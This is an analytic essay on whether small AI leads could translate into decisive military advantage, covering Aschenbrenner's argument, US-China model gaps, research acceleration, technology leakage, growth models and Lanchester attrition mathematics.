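# How small AI capability edges could become decisive military advantages

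## The claim that a small AI lead could win wars outright

Few people dispute that artificial intelligence (AI) will help armed forces that use it well. A much stronger claim has gained ground since 2024: that a country only months or a few years ahead in AI could defeat its rivals outright, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Much of the case for racing to build advanced AI rests on this claim. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count it among four assumptions behind the view that a country should be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They doubt that winning such a race would let a country dominate the losers.

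The claim that a small AI lead could win wars outright is puzzling because, if AI improves smoothly, a country slightly ahead has only slightly better systems.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, applied chess's Elo rating system to countries at war. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where 1 is a certain win and 0.5 an even match. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland. A country that gained ten points a month on its rival would go from even odds to being a ten-to-one favourite in a little over three years, without any sudden jump in ability. The ratings for countries are guesses, and the formula comes from board games.

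*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a sharper mechanism, based on how many decisions ahead a military planner can reliably see. Some moves in war look attractive at first and turn out badly only later (the paper's example is rerouting supplies). If the harm appears only at the seventh decision, a staff that can see seven decisions ahead will avoid a move that a staff limited to six would make. An ordinary improvement that adds one step of foresight would then change the outcome completely. The mechanism is theoretical, and its importance depends on how many real operations involve moves of this kind.

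### Leads in performance and leads in time

A "lead" can mean a capability edge or a time lead. A capability edge is how much better one side's AI or weapons perform at a given moment, written as a ratio where possible. A time lead is how long the follower needs to reach what the leader has now. The同 time lead gives a larger capability edge when progress is faster. A six-month lead amounts to an edge of about 1.4 to 1 if performance doubles every year, and 64 to 1 if it doubles every month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if the growth rate keeps rising, the leader's proportional edge widens even when all sides follow the same growth curve.

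Kokotajlo argued that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, for example, only ammunition would limit the newer side. He reasoned that if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years, or even 0.3 years, should be enough, and that leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

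Kokotajlo later withdrew a further claim, that the front-runner had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the mistake with two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90 per cent of the lead car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents published research that anyone can use, so a leader who depends mostly on everyone else's discoveries is ahead by less time as general progress speeds up.

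This weakens the claim about a single company more than the claim about a large state, which may itself produce a big share of the progress. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo was answering, agreed that a major power might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily".

Neither kind of lead can win a battle until a side builds it into forces able to fight. A fielded edge is the part of a capability edge that a side has already built into such forces. Its results show up in the loss-exchange ratio, which is one side's losses divided by the other's in the same fighting. A side that loses 10 aircraft while shooting down 50 has a ratio of 5 to 1 in its favour.

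### Winning every battle without winning the war

A country with an enormous edge in fielded capability could win every battle and destroy twenty enemy aircraft for each one it lost. It could take islands and sink fleets. But if its enemy still had two nuclear-armed submarines at sea that it could not find, the enemy could respond to a demand for surrender by threatening its cities. Further victories in the air would not reduce that threat.

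In "The Diplomacy of Violence," the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which overcomes an enemy's strength, from the power to hurt, which influences an enemy's choices. "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not," Schelling wrote. A side can keep its power to hurt even after losing on the battlefield.

So the country in the example lacks a decisive military advantage, which means superiority great enough to defeat a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, with losses the winner accepts. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also includes the nuclear deterrent in its definition. The limit on losses is hard to meet. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the leader must bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many difficult technical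 conditions to hold. A country that stopped 99 out of 100 warheads could still lose a city to the last one. Some advocates of an American lead ask for less. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the phrase "robust military superiority", which a country could have without being able to disarm anyone.

A decisive strategic advantage is broader than a decisive military advantage because it can come from any means, including economic ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage that would let one actor achieve "complete world domination". As *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's argument, an intelligent system probably gains this advantage if it goes through an intelligence explosion, a rapidly accelerating rise in its own intelligence.

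A country could also reach such a position without war. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* examines a country that leads in AI and grows until its economy dwarfs all others. Winning a war might also not be enough, since a country might be able to crush one rival and still be unable to run the world.

Even sole possession of a revolutionary weapon may not be enough to win a war outright. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's idea, in which one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world just after 1945 by dropping its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither claim can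 be tested, but the objection also applies to AI, because a side can have a far better weapon and still have too few of them.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known recent statement of the claim is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The argument begins with AI systems doing AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that AI companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon run them at ten times human speed or more. A leading laboratory at the time had a few hundred researchers. Human researchers had been making AI algorithms about three times more efficient each year, and fitting ten years of that progress into one would raise efficiency about 100,000-fold. Aschenbrenner concludes that AGI could lead to superintelligence, AI vastly smarter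 than any human, in less than a year.

The estimate is less extravagant than it first appears, since it assumes that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. Aschenbrenner concedes that researchers need computing power for experiments, and that automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He also concedes that good ideas get harder to find, and that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he guesses would cause a delay of a couple of years. He thinks none of these obstacles would stop the process.

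Aschenbrenner expects the automated scientists to turn to weapons next and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He likens this to an army going from horses and rifles to tanks within a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap does in battle. By his account, an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years routed Iraq. He concludes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

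If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years at the old pace, which is enough to match the Gulf War gap. A one-year lead is worth only ten, and would match that gap only if the century of progress took five years or less. The phrase "less than a decade" allows for that but does not establish it. The conversion also assumes that a rival three years behind in AI is three years behind in fielded weapons.

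Aschenbrenner adds that once robots can do physical work, the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and its factories could turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He writes that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", because better sensors would find the enemy's submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and interceptors would outnumber its remaining missiles by thousands to one.

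A bolder version of the claim is that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If AI improves fast enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Robot factories can hardly matter on that timescale, so the leader would have to win with whatever superintelligence can do almost at once. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader could shut down a rival's military by hacking, threaten the rival's leaders with swarms of small drones, or use engineered pathogens.

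The two versions of the claim fail for different reasons. The version with a lead of years requires a great deal of hardware and the time to build it, while the version with a lead of months requires hardly any hardware but depends almost entirely on attacks that nobody has yet carried out at that scale. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could disarm a nuclear rival. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects military costs to fall far enough for this by the mid-2030s. On these estimates, a lead of a few months would run out long before the leader could use it against nuclear forces, unless the lead grew in the meantime.

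### Six premises

Leave aside the particular weapons, and the argument needs six things to be true:

1. An AI lead becomes a fielded edge. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well forces absorb it, and compared a force that cannot to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".
2. Combat magnifies that edge, so that moderately better forces win by a wide margin.
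3. The edge lasts until the leader can use it. Rivals copy, steal, invent countermeasures and benefit from published research.
4. The rival cannot offset the edge with numbers, whether from existing stocks or from faster production.
5. The rival's nuclear weapons do not cancel it.
6. The rival does not forestall it. Aschenbrenner himself expects "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's AI computing clusters before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead.

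The argument also assumes that the leader can control its own AI. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". They treat this assumption as what separates its supporters from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control altogether.

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so small doubts about each one add up. Suppose someone is fairly confident in each premise and gives it a probability of 0.8. If the premises are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so that person should think the conclusion is probably false. Each premise would need a probability of about 0.89 for the conclusion to be as likely as not.

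But the premises are probably not independent, and this can change the answer a lot. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities of each premise given that the earlier ones hold. Pruet and colleagues observe that the skills of leading AI models have tended to improve together, so whoever reaches one threshold first may reach many first. A country whose AI is good enough to speed up weapons design may then also be ahead in factory automation and in finding submarines. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be abrupt or gradual, and each premise has a probability of 0.95 if it is abrupt and 0.65 if it is gradual. Each premise still averages 0.8, but the chance that all six hold is now about 0.41.

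The sixth premise, by contrast, may become less likely as the first five become more likely, because the more clearly a country is heading for a usable, lasting edge, the more reason its rivals have to stop it while they still can. Pruet and colleagues argue that this applies especially to abrupt progress, because a country that expects sudden defeat may prefer to attack first, while one that expects its rival to gain gradually loses little by waiting. The true figure could therefore fall below 0.26 as well as rise above it.

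## From a lead in AI research to a lead in weapons

The argument's first premise is that a country ahead in AI will also be ahead in weapons. In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is its closest rival, but the size of the lead depends heavily on how one measures it.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese AI models are probably 6 to 9 months behind American ones. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks and judged it about 8 months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to 9 months,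 as Chinese laboratories contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

The gap between the top American and Chinese models is very small when measured by test scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) cites the report's figure for March, an American lead of 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year and 6 per cent in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent.

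Both kinds of measurement can be right, because many tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. A model that scores 97 per cent leads one that scores 94 by 3 points, but it makes half as many mistakes. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the length of the software tasks a model can finish has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can finish tasks only a quarter as long.

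The gap is wider on harder tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) scored models on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, materials science and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 19.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 16.4. The best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, got 10.9, so no Chinese model scored higher than that.

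The comparison closest to military use is in hacking. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at one kind of web programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it trailed the best American models in the cyberattack tests that British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best American models exploited the flaws to gain full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

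So a model that is some months behind can fail every time at the hardest part of a task, while a leading model succeeds about half the time. But Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest American models. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and none of these tests involved steering a drone through jamming, designing a torpedo or planning a military campaign.

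### Turning months into years of technology

A lead of eight months sounds far too short to win a war. The argument depends on research speeding up so much that eight months produces what used to take decades. Call a technology-year the amount of progress that research would make in one year at the old pace. Then:

technology-years ahead = lead in years × speed of research relative to the old pace

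A six-month lead equals 0.5 × 10 = 5 technology-years if research runs at ten times normal speed. It would match the Gulf War coalition's 20 to 30 years only if research ran at 40 to 60 times normal speed. The table shows the required speed for other leads within the range that Epoch AI measured.

| Lead in AI | Speed needed for 20 technology-years | Speed needed for 30 technology-years |
|---|---|---|
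| 4 months | 60 times | 90 times |
| 6 months | 40 times | 60 times |
| 8 months | 30 times | 45 times |
| 14 months | 17 times | 26 times |

The fast pace must also have lasted as long as the lead. If a country's research reached 40 times normal speed only a week ago, the speedup has added less than one technology-year, however far ahead the country's AI is.

Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, which implies research running 30 to 300 times faster. But elsewhere the same essay assumes research runs 10 to 100 times faster, which would make six months worth 5 to 50 years. The low end of that range is well short of the 30 years that the essay's argument requires.

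Research is now speeding up, but by far less than these amounts. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

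If research moves at twice the normal pace, an eight-month lead equals 16 months of normal technological progress. To match the technology gap in the Gulf War, research would have to move 15 to 22 times faster than that.

Research may soon exceed twice the normal pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the model abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

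The greater difficulty is that all these figures describe AI research, while the argument depends on faster weapons research. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. A new explosive or a quieter propeller has to pass physical tests. Pruet and colleagues report that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and that expert opinion varies enormously. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might even slow science down by making flawed theories predict well enough that researchers keep them. Even Microsoft's goal is only a tenfold speed-up, which would turn an eight-month lead in AI into a technological lead of less than seven years.

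### How fast the lead leaks away

The calculation also assumes that the follower stays eight months behind while everything accelerates. The usual objection is that no single project could discover more than the rest of the world combined. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo responds with a simple model in which many projects make discoveries and choose whether to publish them. Each project can use its own secrets and everything that anyone has published, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and hoard their discoveries, and put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

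A numerical example shows the flaw that Kokotajlo later found, which the two cars on the motorway ramp also illustrate. Suppose the leader is 120 discoveries ahead, and the follower gains 10 a month from its own work and from published research. The follower needs a year to reach the leader's present position. If published research then speeds up so that the follower gains 100 a month, it needs only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need a lead of 1,200 discoveries, and published research can't widen its lead because the follower receives that research too.

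After this correction, the argument works only if the leader makes most of its own discoveries and can keep them secret. Kokotajlo thought that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because people would still do the leaking. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. The essay also mentions that Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints past customs. Kokotajlo replied that whole economies leak far more than AI projects do.

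Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects much more leakage. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson observes that merely announcing o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train a new model on the answers of one they buy access to, or take apart a robot they have bought. But Davidson's main reason is that AI supplies thinking, while most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. The most profitable use for American AI would be to instruct workers abroad, for example in German factories, so the new machines would be in Germany from the start. Washington could forbid such sales, but its own companies would lose a great deal of money.

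A rival might also rediscover a secret without stealing it. Pruet and colleagues note that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure internet traffic, and kept it secret for years before academics found it independently. A rival with good enough AI could likewise rediscover a weapons technique that rests on physics or mathematics.

There is current evidence on both sides. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts say this does not fully explain China's progress. Meanwhile, Anthropic seems to be starting to disclose less. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

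Davidson's case is strongest for technology that companies sell. A government does not have to sell its weapons, and can hide many of them until a war. So rivals may take longer to copy the leader's weapons than to copy the AI that helped design them, provided that the leader can build the weapons without foreign factories.

### Growing past everyone else

Davidson's essay is mainly about economic growth, another way to turn a lead in AI into power. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. But if AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more of them, they produce more output, and growth may accelerate. Davidson describes this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k determines how fast it grows.

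If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1 and do not trade or share technology, their sizes are 10 and about 1.7 when kt reaches 0.4, a ratio of 6 to 1. When kt reaches 0.49, the sizes are 100 and about 2, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can hold only for a limited period.

Trade changes the result, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if other countries trade with one another, they form the larger economy and pull ahead. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks that AI could lift the American share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive,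 but the loss might be brief in a fast-growing economy. Davidson again finds leakage the most convincing objection, and concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, turns this dispute into a model. It follows a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their computing hardware. Left alone, the gaps may shrink as technology spreads. Sytsma identifies three ways in which they can grow instead:

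- **Intelligence explosion.** Better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research, so the quality gap feeds itself.
- **Development flywheel.** Wider use of AI provides experience that improves it, and better AI leads to wider use.
- **Hardware reinvestment.** The leader spends its extra income on computing hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from it.

The flywheel, in which use improves quality and quality increases use, widens a lead without an intelligence explosion if βρ > λₓλ_z. Here β and ρ measure the strength of those two effects, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the quality and usage gaps change on their own. If both gaps would otherwise fade by 20 per cent a year, λₓλ_z is (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, so the gaps grow if β and ρ are both above 0.2. In practice the leader usually runs short of hardware before the gaps grow much.

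Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in about 20 per cent of runs, and the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of those hundredfold cases. Hardware reinvestment accounted for 80 cases and the flywheel for only two. A longer initial lead made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

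These percentages depend heavily on one assumption and are not forecasts. Sytsma sampled the rate of change in the quality gap uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so most runs contain one by construction. The upper limit assumes that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up never reaches the follower. If only a tenth stayed private, Sytsma's formula would give an upper limit of about 0.2, and about 40 per cent of the range would be above zero. How fast technology leaks is an input to the model, so the model cannot settle the dispute between Kokotajlo and Davidson.

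The economic route is also slow. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open. This route could support an argument that the leader out-produces its rivals over many years, but it does little to help a country that hopes to win with a lead of months.

### From a model to a fielded weapon

Suppose the leader's AI does make a discovery with military value. Pruet and colleagues give the example of detecting submarines. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, can sense the tiny magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, but existing ones need extreme cold. AI has shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

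If AI found a material for detecting submarines tomorrow, the leader would still be unable to track a rival's fleet. Chemists would have to make the material, and engineers would have to build it into a sensor that survives at sea. The software would need real recordings of the rival's submarines. The navy would have to test the sensor in different waters and weather, because one that mistakes whales for submarines would do more harm than good. The leader would then have to pay for thousands of sensors, manufacture them and lay them at sea. Crews would need training, and commanders would need a plan for responding when a sensor reports a contact. AI could shorten many of these steps, and good simulations might replace some of the tests, but the supply of recordings would still depend on how often the rival's submarines go to sea.

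Pruet and colleagues also point out that if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the field would gain a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines, and before the last one was first deployed, the science would be far beyond what their designers expected. Long-lived equipment cannot change quickly, which helps an attacker with better science, although the attacker's own equipment is subject to the same delays.

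Large weapons programmes have often taken more than a decade. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015. Software and small drones take much less time to develop, and drone makers in Ukraine have changed designs within weeks. An AI lead should therefore appear first in hacking, planning and intelligence analysis, where a new model can do useful work on existing computers.

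Better equipment is not enough if forces use it badly. In 1940 France had many tanks with thicker armour and bigger guns than Germany's, but it spread much of its tank force among infantry units, and many of its tanks had no radio. Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions that could move and communicate together, and defeated France in six weeks.

Delays do not cancel a lead if both sides suffer them equally. What matters is the difference:

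lead in fielded weapons = lead in AI + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If the leader is 8 months ahead in AI and both sides take three years to field what they discover, the leader fields each discovery 8 months earlier. If the leader takes three years and the follower takes two, the follower fields it 4 months earlier. A modest difference in how quickly two bureaucracies field new technology can therefore outweigh the entire present American lead.

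This lends some support to Danzig's view that absorption matters more than the technology. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking one part of absorption, which is how long a country's computing power takes to become available after its government decides to use it for a national purpose. A country could have more computers than its rival and still lose a crisis because it took longer to put them to use.

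Governments may also be unable to use their own country's best models freely. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had earlier ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

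In the tests by Kan and colleagues, only OpenAI and Anthropic were far ahead of everyone else, and they account for most of the American lead. The Pentagon is in a legal fight with Anthropic. It can still turn to OpenAI, so it has not lost access to the best models, but benchmarks that compare countries don't reflect such disputes.

The Pentagon is also reorganising to use autonomous weapons, and plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. That ten-month wait is longer than most estimates of how far Chinese AI is behind. By the time the command opens, China could have models as good as those American forces had when the memo went out. Whether that helps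 China will depend on how quickly its own forces can adopt them.

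## How attrition turns a small edge into unequal losses

The argument's second premise is that combat magnifies a small edge. Suppose a country's AI lead lets each of its drones destroy enemy drones 20 per cent faster than the enemy's drones destroy its own. Under this premise, the country would win by far more than 20 per cent. Without the magnification, it would lose five drones for every six it shot down, and its lead would be worth little because both sides would wear out at nearly the same rate.

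The standard mathematical case for this premise comes from *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. He argued that different laws govern ancient battles, in which a shield could stop a sword, and modern ones, in which the only defence against a rifleman is to shoot first.

### The linear law

Imagine two lines of swordsmen in a narrow pass. Each soldier in front fights one opponent, and any extra soldiers wait behind until a comrade falls. Let A and B be the numbers still alive on each side, and let a and b be the rates at which one soldier of each side kills an opponent. The number of duels at any moment equals the size of the smaller force, m. So the losses per minute are:

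dA/dt = −bm and dB/dt = −am

Side A therefore loses b soldiers for every a soldiers that side B loses, however many are waiting behind. Adding up the losses from the start of the battle, when the numbers were A₀ and B₀, gives the linear law:

a(A₀ − A) = b(B₀ − B)

Side A wins a fight to the finish if aA₀ is greater than bB₀. Numbers and quality count equally, so a side with half as many soldiers needs soldiers twice as good to match its opponent.

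Artillery fired blindly into an area follows the same law for a different reason. A shell is more likely to hit someone if the area holds more people, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. The equations become dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB, and dividing one by the other cancels the product AB. In *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003) point out that the two kinds of fight produce identical totals of dead, so casualty counts alone aren't enough to tell which one took place.

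### The square law

Riflemen on open ground can all shoot at once, and each can pick a new target as soon as the last one falls. A side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it and how well they shoot:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives aA dA = bB dB. Adding this up over the battle gives the square law:

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

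Side A now wins a fight to the finish if aA₀² is greater than bB₀². Numbers are squared but quality is not, because an extra rifleman adds firepower and gives the enemy one more target to hit, while a better rifle only adds firepower.

In Lanchester's example, an army of 1,000 fights an equally good army of 1,000 one half at a time. It loses 134 men while destroying the first 500, and has 707 left after destroying the second. With swords, the same manoeuvre would gain nothing and the two armies would wipe each other out.

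The square law makes it hard for a country to offset smaller numbers with better weapons. If side A faces N times its own number, it breaks even only when a/b = N². Outnumbered three to one, it needs weapons nine times as good, compared with three times under the linear law. Outnumbered ten to one, it needs weapons a hundred times as good. Germany had this problem on a smaller scale with its Me 262 jet fighters.

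"Quality" here means the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units, and a better weapon can raise that rate in two ways. According to Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, a US Navy lieutenant named J. V. Chase worked out the square law for battleships in 1902, twelve years before Lanchester. Chase separated a ship's firepower from its staying power, which is the number of hits it can take before it is out of action. Ships that hit twice as hard and survive twice as many hits have the fourfold quality (2 × 2) that the square law requires against twice as many ships.

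The same AI software might improve both a drone's accuracy and its ability to avoid being hit. If it lets the drone hit 20 per cent more often and also makes it 20 per cent harder to hit, the drone's overall edge is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

### Equal numbers, unequal weapons

If both sides start with the same number of units and fight until one has none left, the fraction of the better side that survives is √(1 − b/a) under the square law and 1 − b/a under the linear law. The table also shows the loss-exchange ratio in the winner's favour under the square law.

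| Capability edge (a/b) | Winner's survivors, linear law | Winner's survivors, square law | Loss-exchange ratio, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 1.20 | 17% | 41% | 1.7 |
| 1.44 | 31% | 55% | 2.2 |
| 2.00 | 50% | 71% | 3.4 |

In every row the loser has nothing left. Under the square law, a side with an edge of 5 per cent keeps more than a fifth of its force, and even an edge of 1 per cent leaves the winner a tenth. Lanchester described evenly matched forces as "unstable", because any advantage tends to grow. The side that falls behind has fewer guns firing, so the other side's losses slow down and the gap widens.

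The loss-exchange ratio grows much less. With an edge of 1.2, the winner destroys 1.7 enemy units for each one it loses. The result is one-sided mainly because the winner still has an army at the end. But it has lost 59 per cent of the army it started with, and a government might not call that a decisive military advantage.

### Stopping before the end

Armies usually retreat or surrender long before they are all dead. Suppose that 100 units fight 100, that one side has a 20 per cent edge, and that the weaker side withdraws after losing 30 units. Putting B = 70 into the square law gives:

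1.2 × (100² − A²) = 100² − 70², so A ≈ 76

The better side has lost about 24 units and the weaker side 30. The loss-exchange ratio is 1.24, barely above the 1.2 that the weapons would give without any magnification. Reaching this point takes about a fifth of the time that a fight to the finish would take, and most of the magnification would have come later.

The balance in the next battle depends on whether each side replaces its losses. If neither does, the battle starts at 76 units against 70. The better side's total advantage is then 1.2 × (76/70)², or about 1.4, so the magnification carries over from one battle to the next. If both sides return to 100 units, the advantage falls back to 1.2. If only the weaker side does, it outnumbers its opponent 100 to 76 and becomes the stronger side by about 1.4 to 1. A rival that replaces its losses faster could therefore win the war despite narrowly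 losing battles along the way.

### Missiles and the salvo model

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire that wears down both sides. Modern warships fight differently, because a few missiles arrive together, the target can shoot them down, and one or two hits may put a ship out of action. Hughes, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote a separate model for this. In one salvo, side B loses:

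ΔB = (αA − yB)/x

Here α is the number of well-aimed missiles that each A ship fires, y is the number that each B ship shoots down, and x is the number of hits needed to disable a B ship. The loss can't be less than zero or more than B.

If two fleets of ten ships exchange fire once, and each ship fires 4 missiles, each fleet faces 40 missiles. Suppose one hit disables a ship, and ships in the first fleet can each intercept 4 missiles while those in the second can intercept only 3. The first fleet stops all 40 missiles and loses no ships, but 10 missiles get through to the second and disable all ten of its ships. Under the square law, a fleet with the same one-third edge would still win, but it would lose half its force.

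But the edge matters only near the threshold. A fleet that doubles its interceptions from 1 per ship to 2 still loses everything, and one that goes from 4 to 5 gains nothing because it was already stopping every missile. The rival can also raise the threshold by firing 25 per cent more missiles. If its ships fire 5 each instead of 4, fifty arrive, ten get through, and the better-defended fleet loses all ten ships.

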